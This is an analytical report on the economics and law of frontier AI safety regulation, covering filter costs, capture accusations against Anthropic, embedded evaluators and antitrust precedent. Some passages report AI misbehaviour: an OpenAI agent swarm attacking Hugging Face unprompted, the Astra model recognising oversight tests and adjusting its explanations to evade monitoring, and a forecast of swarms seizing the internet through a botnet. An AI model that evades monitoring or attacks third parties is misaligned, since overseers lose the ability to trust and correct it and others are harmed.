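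Suppose both developers in the example spend 40% of their revenue on computing for customers (an invented share). The first version of the filter would cost the larger one $1.9 billion a year and the smaller one $48 million, or 9.5% of revenue for each. The second version would cost them $80 million and $2 million, or 0.4% each. A cost that grows with use doesn't put the smaller developer at a disadvantage, but the first version would have cost that developer 13 times as much as all the paperwork.

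No state law requires either version.

### What publication saves a rival

A rival that had to invent its own filter would pay for the research as well as the computing. Suppose that inventing one takes 20 specialists one year, and that adapting a published design takes five specialists the same time. At the testers' salary in The Future Society's estimate, publication cuts the cost from about $9.2 million to $2.3 million. For the developer with $510 million in revenue, the cost falls from 1.8% of revenue to 0.45%. For the larger developer, the saving is negligible.

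The cheaper design saves far more. Suppose the law required a filter and the leader were the developer with $20 billion in revenue. It has half the market, and elasticities are the same as in the earlier pricing example. Prices rise by half the increase in rivals' costs. If rivals can only copy the 2025 filter, prices rise by about 4.7% and the leader takes in an extra $950 million. If they can copy the 2026 filter, prices rise by 0.2% and the leader takes in an extra $40 million. A leader that expected such a law and wanted to burden its rivals would use the cheap filter itself and keep the design secret.

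Anthropic published the design, which counts against such a plan. But it may have given up less than $900 million worth of advantage, because much of the idea was already public. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on monitoring Google's models, traces the practice of running a check that needs little compute before one that needs more to 2001 work on image recognition. It also cites a 2025 study led by Cunningham, first author of Anthropic's later paper, which found that such a system works nearly as well as the compute-heavy classifier while using little more compute than the probe.

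The citation shows that people working on Google's models knew Anthropic's research, but not how much money Google saved, since its own researchers might have reached the same design without it. *Exstill* (2026) describes wider adoption, with freely available filters now following the pattern that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each made public. A small developer can start from one of these filters.

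Other safeguards remain expensive. *Exstill* also notes that OpenAI monitors its Astra model for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools for outside customers, and that OpenAI calls the computing cost significant. Without a figure, nobody outside the company can tell whether a rival could afford to do the same.

### Which rivals are exposed

Start-ups avoid most of the legal costs. A start-up that adapts someone else's model seems to fall outside New York's definition of a frontier developer, which covers a company that has itself used, or plans to use, the threshold amount of computing. Start-ups are more exposed to customers' demands than to the law. A bank that asks every supplier for an audit report will also ask a start-up with $20 million in revenue.

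**Large late adopters** such as xAI and Meta have the most safety practices to add. Both 2025 editions of the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter rules, gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind grades in the C range and xAI and Meta grades in the D range. These grades predate the state laws, so they show which companies had the most to change but may not reflect what those companies have done since. Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign the European Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

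Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $165 billion, so $3.6 million of paperwork would be about 0.002% of it. The larger financial risk to Meta is a safeguard that delays a model or makes it less useful. Senator Wiener's office named Meta among the companies whose voluntary commitments SB 53 would turn into law "to establish a level playing field". For a company that had already made those commitments, the law mainly removes the option of quietly dropping them.

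For open-weight developers, a percentage of revenue can be badly misleading. A filter works because the developer's own computers run it, but people who download the model can leave the filter out and change the model itself. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* describes versions of open-weight models from which third parties have removed the tendency to refuse, many of them available on Hugging Face.

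If a law required a filter that kept working after release, an open-weight developer couldn't comply just by spending 1% of its computing bill. It would have to build in safeguards that users couldn't remove, or stop releasing the parameters. Such a law could be justified if the danger were serious enough, but it would end the company's business model. Current state laws don't go that far. New York counts making a model available for modification or copying as deployment, so a large open-weight developer must publish a framework and a report, but it chooses its own safeguards.

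The AI Alliance, an industry group that promotes open-source AI, warned in its *RAISE Act campaign* that the 2025 bill would threaten open source in New York. The group was defending its members' interests, and the legislature later replaced much of the bill's text. The group's concern about open models would apply more strongly to any future rule that required a specific filter.

**Chinese developers.** New York's law applies to any frontier model that operates even partly in the state, wherever its developer is based. Enforcing it against a company with no office or assets there would be hard, particularly if the company only posts a model for others to download. Tom's Hardware cites Mozilla's September 2026 estimate that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones, and reports that Chinese open-weight models were undercutting American rivals on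 price.

Customers can switch to these models, which limits what an American leader can gain from a standard. But at least some Chinese companies appear to spend money on safety too. Tom's Hardware mentions a Reuters report that ByteDance was recruiting researchers for a new alignment team.

### Signs that the strategy is failing

A leading AI company that publishes a safeguard to change what rivals do should decide in advance what would count as failure. Otherwise it can cite a growing number of published policies as a success even if its rivals behave as they did before.

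A rival may publish a policy and not follow it. Missed deadlines are an early sign. xAI published a draft risk policy in February 2025 and promised a revised one within three months, but didn't release it until August. A better check is to compare each developer's framework with the report on its latest model. If a developer promises outside testing before release in its framework but names no tester in the report, it may have saved the cost of the test.

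Outsiders will soon have more information. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that auditors must identify material departures from the law's requirements, and that developers must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. But METR (2026) notes that neither the framework requirement nor the audit requirement applies in Illinois until January 2028. Until then, a false claim may surface only through a whistleblower, an investigation or an accident.

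*Rivals ignore the benchmark and win customers.* In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department stopped using Claude. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that, hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement allowed a wide range of military uses.

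The dispute was about how a customer could use the models rather than about a filter or a test, but it shows how quickly a competitor can take a sale from a company that sets limits. It also drew consumers to Anthropic, whose app rose to the top of Apple's download chart within days. A leader should therefore track sales by type of customer. Consumers who reward a cautious company make up for lost government contracts only if they bring in comparable revenue, and a jump in downloads may not last.

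The clearest case of a leader weakening its own standard is Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, which dropped its commitment to hold back inadequately protected models. The new policy, as quoted by Axios, promises to delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The promise therefore ends if a rival catches up, and Anthropic decides for itself whether that has happened.

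The change weakens the policy as an example to others. A rival four months behind has no reason to slow down, since closing the gap would also let Anthropic speed up. The change also suggests that publishing the policy had not raised rivals' costs enough to protect a company that followed it strictly. Anthropic gave a similar reason for making it.

OpenAI wrote a similar exception into its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, allowing it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that the change didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

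OpenAI's exception depends on what a rival releases, while Anthropic's depends on how close its rivals are. Under either, the least careful competitor can influence how careful the leader is. Neither exception proves bad faith, because a safeguard that only one company uses may do little to prevent a disaster if customers can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the companies brought this on themselves, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. Anthropic's support for SB 53 counts against his claim, though the bill came two years after Anthropic's first policy and was much weaker.

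*A weak method becomes the rule.* The flaws in a popular method can spread with it, as happened with RiskMetrics. AI methods can become outdated within months. If a regulator had copied Anthropic's design in 2025 and required separate filters for questions and answers, every developer would have had to keep paying for that design, even though Anthropic soon replaced it with a better one at a fraction of the cost.

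The same could happen with a safeguard that becomes less reliable as models improve. For example, developers have long checked models' written reasoning for problems. Tom's Hardware reports that when OpenAI tested whether Astra could evade oversight, it found the model's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that Astra sometimes recognised the test and adjusted its explanations. A law requiring developers to monitor written reasoning would cost them as much as before but protect people less.

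Audits can hide this kind of failure. Illinois requires companies to show that they meet "their own standards" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), so a developer with an outdated filter could pass every year if its framework still called for that filter. A regulator can reduce the risk by requiring a result instead of a design. It could cap how often a filter misses dangerous requests in a test that officials update, and ask developers to report how often the filter refuses harmless ones. A rival could then meet the standard with the cheapest method available to it, including one the leader had never thought of.

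## Judging the charge of regulatory capture

Officials who write rules for frontier AI have to learn about it from the few companies that build it, and those companies have an interest in the rules. Critics of Anthropic call its safety campaign regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape public rules for their own benefit.

The economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argued that an industry usually acquires regulation and has it run mainly for its own benefit. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth millions to each established firm while costing each customer a few dollars, so the firms lobby hard and the customers barely notice. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airlines since 1938.

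In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained why such rules also attract sincere supporters. Baptists in the American South wanted liquor shops closed on Sundays for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, wanted the same law because it closed their legal competitors for a day. They profited from the Baptists' public campaign without having to meet them. The bootleggers' profit doesn't show whether Sunday closing was a good idea.

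Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) applies Yandle's story to Anthropic, but with the company in both roles.

### Sacks's accusation and the first replies

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was answering a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, about being both hopeful about AI and afraid of it.

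Clark called the attack perplexing, and Amodei published a longer answer a week later. He wrote that Anthropic has no reason to harm start-ups because it sells to tens of thousands of them. This argument is weak, because a start-up that buys Claude isn't a competitor, and Anthropic could want many customers and few rival developers. He also wrote that Anthropic had supported the revenue exemption in California's SB 53 and proposed an early version of it. This is a better answer, since anyone can read the exemption in the law.

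Sacks returned to the subject in August 2026, after leaving the post. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, he said Anthropic was using fear to get rules that only it could easily follow, and that those rules would eliminate start-ups and open-source models. He compared a federal AI agency to the DMV, the state offices that license American drivers, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval while China went ahead.

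Amodei replied that it depends on what the regulation contains. He said Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt less capable models or companies below a certain revenue or training budget.

Kahn mostly agreed with Amodei. He wrote that big restaurant chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison helps Amodei less than it seems to, because only a handful of companies can train a frontier model. Losing one of them would matter a good deal, while closing ten restaurants would hardly affect a city with thousands.

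### What Amodei's essay proposes

Critics now base much of their case on Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He argues for slowing down because AI has begun to speed up its own development, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Il Foglio objects that he doesn't explain how he arrived at this forecast. The objection is fair because the forecast makes the proposal urgent.

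By "pacing" Amodei means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it, while training continues. He proposes three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like that of its own employees. The evaluators check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models.
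2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step by itself and called on governments to make other frontier companies match it. Il Foglio calls this a classic case of raising rivals' costs.

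Other passages support the critics' case. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he prefers regulating all American frontier companies because regulation also reaches those unwilling to cooperate. He also asks for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies can discuss safety. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies asked whether the waiver would strengthen the largest developers. Stan's (2026) *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* reports that four consumers have already sued over the alleged agreement to slow down.

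The text gives less support to the claim that Amodei wants to crush small companies, because all three steps concern frontier developers or governments. The American Conservative responds with an example from the Great Depression, when Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed trade associations that would keep prices high. His plan spared firms with fewer than 50 employees, but the large ones would still have stopped competing with each other. Exempting small firms can therefore answer the charge that a plan shuts them out without answering the charge that large firms are colluding.

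Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes what he writes but still distrusts the plan. He thinks that every proposal benefits Anthropic and that the company will revise any that gets in its way. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its scaling policy partly supports the second claim.

### Audits, liability and who pays for harm

Erick Erickson makes the most specific economic argument in a Townhall column. An audit is a fixed cost that a large company can easily bear but a start-up may not. Liability, the duty to pay for harm, grows with the harm a product does. A company that wanted to burden small rivals would therefore support audits and say little about liability. Erickson notes that the September essay doesn't mention product liability.

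Suppose every developer has to buy a $1 million audit, and claims for harm average $1 for every 1,000 conversations (both figures are invented). A start-up with 10 million conversations a year would pay $1 million for the audit and $10,000 in claims. A leader with 100 billion conversations would pay the same for the audit but $100 million in claims. The leader would prefer a law that replaced liability with audits.

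Amodei rejects that exchange in his November essay. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that regulation should not weaken existing liability and that complying with an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. He also opposes broad preemption, in which a federal law stops states from making their own rules.

A draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, and that leaked in October, is harder to reconcile with this. Mowshowitz described it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act that would have overridden a significant amount of state law. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, objected that it also set an enormously high bar for the government to block a company's systems. Either Anthropic changed its mind or the essay goes further than the company's lobbying. The next bill Anthropic supports will be better evidence of its position than the essay or the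 draft bill.

Sacks goes further than Erickson and argues that liability already gives companies enough reason to be careful. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that two chief executives added that customers abandon AI agents that misbehave. The July attack weakens the argument about customers because it harmed a third party, so OpenAI's customers had no loss to react to. Liability does cover third parties, but only after the harm, and only up to what the developer owns. That limit matters most for small developers, which own less. Liability therefore favours them in two ways. They pay less because they do less harm in total, and they can avoid paying part of the damages for a very large accident.

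### Who the evaluators work for

If a law required outside evaluators, whoever chose and paid them would have influence over every developer. Sacks, as quoted in the Townhall column, says METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) makes the stronger claim that Anthropic and its associates directly control the institutions its proposed rules would rely on.

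Some of the alleged ties are real. The American Conservative says that METR gets part of its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. Karnofsky has disclosed the marriage in his writing, and he left the foundation before joining Anthropic. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing. Both accounts can be true, because a foundation's grant isn't a payment from Anthropic. METR could still hesitate to offend a company with close ties to its donors.

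The Townhall column wrongly says that Dustin Moskovitz, who funds many AI safety groups, led Anthropic's first large investment round. Anthropic's 2021 announcement names Jaan Tallinn as the leader and Moskovitz as one of several participants. The mistake barely weakens the argument, because Tallinn also funds such groups, but it is a reason to check the column's other details. Erickson discloses that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote almost all of the column at his request.

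The terms METR obtained are evidence that Anthropic does not directly control it, since Anthropic would not have needed to negotiate with an organisation it controlled. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Under the terms Anthropic announced in October 2026, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require them to remove information in narrow categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

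METR still depends on Anthropic's permission. Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf points out that the government requires banks to accept supervisors. The New Indian Express adds that bank supervisors work for the government, while Anthropic invited its evaluators.

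Karpf also worries about pay. He says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at about $400,000 a year, so an evaluator who works beside its staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one. An evaluator who hopes to be hired has a reason to judge the company leniently, even if METR as an organisation has none.

Anthropic has published a standard for evaluators that can be used to judge its own choices. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios modelos de IA* (2026) lists the standard's four conditions: expertise, economic and operational independence, enough access, and freedom to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews Anthropic's work on biological risks, doesn't yet meet the fourth because it needs the company's approval before it publishes.

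Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business also evaluates Anthropic's models, may have trouble with the second. The American Conservative says Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years. If so, the $200 million a year is only about 0.3% of Accenture's roughly $70 billion in revenue, but it could be most of the income of the unit that does the evaluating.

Anthropic's proposal for a federal law would deal with part of this problem. According to The Decoder, it would require developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from seeking out the most lenient one. That would be considerably better than the present arrangement, in which Anthropic picks its own evaluators.

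### Why a company might want everyone slowed down

A company can gain from a common rule without wanting to shut anyone out. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of winning the enormous prize for finishing first, while safety lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would hurt everyone, whichever company caused it.

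An invented example, much simpler than their model, shows the problem. Two laboratories compete for a prize worth 100. If a catastrophe happened, each would lose 100 and neither would win the prize.

| Choices | Chance of catastrophe | First laboratory's expected gain | Second laboratory's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful, equal chances | 10% | 35 | 35 |
| First hurries and has a 70% chance of winning | 15% | 44.5 | 10.5 |
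| Both hurry, equal chances | 20% | 20 | 20 |

If both laboratories are careful, for instance, each has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe and then an even chance of winning the prize. That is worth 45 on average, minus 10 for the 10% chance of losing 100, which leaves 35. But each laboratory does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both hurry and end up with 20. A rule that made both careful would leave each better off by 15, and neither would gain at the other's expense.

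If each laboratory lost 250 in a catastrophe, both would still hurry, although each would then expect to lose 10. If one quit and the other had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the one that quit would expect to lose 25 instead of 10 and would have no chance at the prize. Similarly, in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, companies above a certain number of competitors keep racing even though they expect building AGI to do them more harm than good.

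They also find that dividing the same resources among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita says that companies may sometimes support regulation because common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. This would explain why a chief executive warns of disaster while spending billions on AI, a combination that critics often treat as proof of bad faith.

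The model also gives some support for Anthropic acting first, because one company's commitment to go more slowly leads its competitors to slow down too, provided the commitment is credible. Outside evaluators could help make it credible. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a related model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace if they can hide what their systems can do.

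But one policy Dziuda suggests is to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. If the model is right, a rule that shut out a rival might make the race safer, so an official couldn't reject it for that reason alone. The official would have to weigh the added safety against higher prices and the power of the remaining companies. Because the result comes from mathematics rather than data on what laboratories spend, it can't show how large either effect would be.

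A company may support regulation to get relief from a race or to keep out newcomers, and these aims call for different rules. For the first, the rule must bind the company's closest competitors, and for the second, it must reach companies that are still small. SB 53, with its $500 million revenue threshold, fits the first aim much better. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have fitted either because of its spending test.

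### Influence that weakens rules

Sacks fears that companies will get too much regulation. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei and three co-authors, draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts, who were instead mainly concerned that industry influence would produce no rules, weak rules, or rules that served some goals at the expense of others.

The experts most often mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials work on, which came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of the information that officials receive in 9. Influence over the media and officials' deference to high-status companies each came up in 7. These counts reflect what the experts noticed and don't measure how often the companies succeeded. The interviews also predate all the state laws on frontier AI.

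A laboratory that publishes a safety method uses at least two of these channels, by drawing officials' attention to a problem and supplying the evidence about the solution. This can serve the public if the evidence is good, but it becomes dangerous when officials have no other source. Wei and colleagues therefore recommended building expertise inside government and providing independent funding outside it.

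More recent events fit both fears. The New Indian Express reports that a proposed self-regulatory body for AI was abandoned in August 2026 after the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI called the president and argued that it would entrench the top three laboratories. They may have been right, but they were also large companies blocking a rule they disliked.

The same article questions the charge of capture because the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, and a company doesn't usually capture a regulator that is punishing it. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because a company can lose a fight with the Pentagon and still get the law it wants from Congress or a state.

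### Six questions for a particular rule

An official or journalist can examine one rule at a time, but can't settle whether Anthropic is "capturing regulation" in general. The table applies six questions to the disclosure duties in SB 53 and to a possible law requiring embedded evaluators at every frontier company.

| Question | SB 53's disclosure duties | A law requiring embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|
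| Does the rule ask for what the leader already does? | Mostly | Yes, since October 2026 |
| Do rivals pay more than the leader? | Not much more in dollars | They could, if few evaluators qualify |
| Has the leader released enough for rivals to comply? | Yes | It has described the terms, but rivals still need the people |
| Are small firms exempt? | Yes, from the framework duty | It depends on the bill |
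| Does the leader back rules that cost it? | Yes, modestly | Yes, though it keeps some control |
| Would the safety case stand if the leader gained nothing? | Yes, for a limited benefit | Yes for access, no for letting companies choose |

The first answer is the same for both and proves little, because a leader that already follows a practice can profit from a rule requiring it, whether or not the rule is fair.

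The second and third show the largest difference. A rival can meet SB 53 by writing a framework, which would cost a few million dollars at most, and it can work from the many already published. Six embedded evaluators at the $400,000 that Karpf mentions would cost a developer a similar amount, $2.4 million a year, but ten developers would need 60 people who understand frontier models, don't work for a laboratory and would turn down a laboratory salary. METR is so far the only organisation with Anthropic's highest level of access. If a law accepted only METR, or only evaluators with experience inside a frontier laboratory, a new developer might have to wait for a team while Anthropic already had one.

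SB 53 sets a fixed threshold for exemptions, but Amodei's September essay refers only to "frontier" companies, which a bill could define by revenue, spending or computing power. Depending on the definition, a new company might need evaluators before it had any customers.

On the fifth question, SB 53 burdened Anthropic by turning its own promises into legal duties. Amodei counts his support for the bill among the company's costly choices. But Anthropic reduced the burden by writing a separate "frontier compliance framework" for the law alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Calvin says the framework is weaker than the policy and contains no binding limits on how the company uses models internally. Mowshowitz sees it as a sign that Anthropic is willing to write one submission for the law and another "for real".

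Anthropic risks leaked trade secrets and embarrassing reports by embedding evaluators. According to Hot Air's summary, Anthropic's November principles would also let the government block the training or internal use of a dangerous model, which could hurt a leading developer most. But a yes to the fifth question can't clear a company by itself, because Hviid and Olczak showed that a company can still profit from sponsoring a costly rule.

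For the last question, an official imagines that Anthropic had left the industry before the law passed. California would still have had reason to want risk reports from the remaining developers, because the legislature had found that not all of them reported consistently. The reports are of limited benefit, since each developer chooses its own safeguards. There would also still be a case for giving outsiders access inside laboratories. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test of an unreleased model, and outsiders who examine only finished products would never have seen that test.

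The critics are right that nothing in that case requires laboratories to choose their own evaluators. A legislature could have a public body license several evaluation organisations and assign them to developers, with an industry levy to pay them. It could also let a developer start work if no evaluator was available within a fixed time, provided officials did the checking themselves. Like the taxi town's garage rule, this would make the same inspection open to every firm. A law that required each developer to find an evaluator approved by the existing laboratories would be closer to the workshop rule, even if the danger were real.

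## Where competition law draws the line

American antitrust law lets a company lobby for a rule that would ruin its competitors, but the company can break the law by agreeing with those competitors to be more careful. Courts look first at how a company brought a standard about, and often never consider what the standard cost each firm. The legal distinction therefore doesn't match the one between levelling and exclusion. The large taxi firm that persuades its town to require private workshops commits no antitrust offence, even though the rule puts its rival out of business. Two taxi firms that agree to keep every car off the road one day a month for brake checks might commit one, even though the checks cost both firms the same per car.

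The antitrust risk rises as a laboratory moves from only publishing its methods to lobbying, then to steering a standards body, and finally to making agreements with competitors.

### Publishing alone

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so breaking it takes at least two parties. A laboratory that decides on its own to publish a filter has not made an agreement, and neither has a rival that copies it. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a complaint against regional telephone companies that had stayed out of each other's territories, because the complaint described similar behaviour without facts suggesting an agreement. By the same reasoning, a dozen similar frontier safety policies don't by themselves amount to a conspiracy.

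Section 2 of the Act can apply to a single firm, but only if it has monopoly power or is close to getting it, and uses improper means to get or keep that power. Publishing a method usually helps rivals, and keeping one secret is normally legal too. In *Berkey Photo v. Eastman Kodak* (1979), a federal appeals court held that Kodak had no duty to warn a competitor about a new camera and film format before launching them.

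The wording of a publication can still create legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) uses its separate power over "unfair methods of competition" against companies that invite a rival to collude, even if the rival ignores them. In 2006 it reached a settlement with Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons, whose executives had told stock analysts on a public call that Valassis would stop undercutting its only rival if the rival did the same. A laboratory that promises to wait 14 days before using a new model, whatever anyone else does, therefore takes less legal risk than one that promises to wait if its three closest competitors do.

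### Lobbying for a law

In 1949 a group of eastern railroads hired a publicity firm to turn lawmakers and the public against long-distance trucks, which were taking their freight. The firm placed material that seemed to come from independent citizens' groups. Pennsylvania's governor vetoed a bill that would have let trucks carry heavier loads. The truckers sued, and in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) the Supreme Court ruled for the railroads. It held that the Sherman Act doesn't cover attempts to influence the passage or enforcement of laws, even attempts meant to destroy a competitor.

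In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Supreme Court extended this petitioning immunity to lobbying government agencies. Large coal companies and the miners' union had urged the Secretary of Labor to set a high minimum wage for suppliers of coal to a federal power agency, which would hurt small mines. The Court protected that request but not the alleged private deal at the centre of Williamson's analysis, in which the union would impose the large companies' wage scale on the small ones. That deal could have had the same effect on a small mine's costs, but it did not go through the government.

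The immunity has an exception for shams. Under *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993), a lawsuit is a sham if no reasonable person could expect it to succeed and the company brings it to hurt a rival through the proceedings themselves. A laboratory might meet that test if it filed dozens of hopeless complaints with New York's new AI office to delay a competitor's release. Asking for a biological filter rule isn't a sham, because the laboratory wants the rule. The exception therefore hardly applies to raising rivals' costs, since the sponsor profits only if its lobbying succeeds.

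Immunity also does not cover pressure applied through the market. In 1983 about 100 lawyers who defended poor clients in Washington, D.C., stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that their boycott was illegal even though its purpose was to change a law. Laboratories may jointly ask Congress to require a delay, but this case makes it risky for them to agree to start one themselves in order to force Congress to act.

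### Unocal's patented petrol

In Noerr, the Supreme Court protected a misleading publicity campaign from antitrust liability. The law is less clear on whether a company may mislead a regulator about its own technology, a question that a case involving the oil company Unocal nearly resolved.

Unocal's scientists studied how the properties of petrol affect a car's exhaust, and the company applied for a patent on the results in December 1990. In June 1991 it presented the research to the California Air Resources Board, which was writing rules for cleaner fuel. In August it told the board that its data were "nonproprietary" and available to anyone who asked. It didn't mention the patent application. That November the board adopted rules that overlapped heavily with what Unocal was trying to patent.

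Other refiners spent billions of dollars rebuilding their plants to make the new fuel. Unocal received its first patent in 1994 and announced it in January 1995, about a year before the rules took effect. Six refiners sued to overturn the patent and lost. In 1997 a jury awarded Unocal 5.75 cents for each infringing gallon, or about $69 million for five months of sales. If refiners had passed on that entire royalty, a driver would have paid about 86 cents more to fill a 15-gallon tank.

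In March 2003 the FTC issued a complaint alleging that Unocal had gained a monopoly by deceiving the board and the other refiners. An administrative judge dismissed it that November, mainly because he thought petitioning immunity covered Unocal's statements to the board. In July 2004 the five commissioners reversed him and sent the case to trial. They reasoned that immunity need not protect deliberate falsehoods that undermine a proceeding in which officials depend on a company for the facts. No court reviewed that conclusion. Chevron agreed to buy Unocal in 2005, and the companies settled the case by promising to stop enforcing the patents and collecting royalties on them.

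Unocal had given its research away but kept the right to charge for using it. The earlier two-laboratory example shows why that combination is profitable. If the leader publishes its filter and the rival matches the leader's cost of 2, a standard is worth 38.7 to the leader. If the leader also holds a patent and charges the rival a royalty of 3 per unit, the rival's safety cost rises to 5 and it sells 27.3 units. The leader then earns 920.1 from its own product and 82 in royalties, which makes the standard worth 180.3, more than four times as much. Because the leader has still shown the regulator a working method, it doesn't have to choose, as it usually would, between making a standard likely and keeping an advantage under it.

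A method can't have this effect if its owner lets everyone use it for free, as Volvo did with its seat belt and OpenAI did with gpt-oss-safeguard. Before drafting a rule, an official should therefore check whether the laboratory owns or has applied for any patent that a developer would need in order to comply.

Hiding a patent from a private standards body doesn't always break the law either. The FTC ruled in 2006 that Rambus, a designer of computer memory, had deceived such a body. A federal appeals court overturned the ruling in 2008 because the FTC hadn't shown that the body would have chosen another technology if it had known about the patents. If the body would have chosen the same technology and only bargained for lower royalties, the court said, Rambus's silence had not harmed competition.

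### Steering a standards body

A private association does not become a legislature when legislatures adopt its standards. The National Fire Protection Association, for example, publishes an electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 its members voted on whether to approve plastic tubing for electrical wires, a competitor to steel tubing. Before the vote, Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel tubing, and other steel companies signed up 230 new members, including employees' spouses, and paid more than $100,000 to get them to the meeting. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

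The steel companies argued that they were in effect lobbying the governments that would adopt the code. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) because the association's members included companies with a financial interest in the outcome, and nobody had elected or appointed them to serve the public. The plaintiff had limited its damages to sales it lost because of the code's own influence on buyers, so the verdict didn't cover losses caused by governments adopting the code.

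Companies can still take part in standards work and argue for their own products. The Court approved of private standards based on experts' objective judgements and set through procedures that keep biased members from controlling the result. A laboratory can support that process by sending test data to a committee, but filling the committee with its own employees or business partners would repeat what Allied Tube did.

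*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned how a standard was interpreted after its adoption. The society's boiler code required a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low. An executive of the leading manufacturer was vice-chairman of the committee responsible for that part of the code. In 1971, after Hydrolevel, a small competitor, won an important customer with a time-delay device, the executive helped draft a question to the society about such devices. The committee's chairman wrote a reply suggesting that they were unsafe, and the manufacturer's salesmen showed it to customers. The Supreme Court held the society itself liable, although it had gained nothing.

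That case gives bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum a reason to watch their volunteers. If one laboratory's employee used the Forum's letterhead to tell a customer whether a rival's filter met the Forum's recommendations, every member's money could be at risk. A 2004 law limits damages against standards organisations that notify the government of their work, but it doesn't cover the companies that take part.

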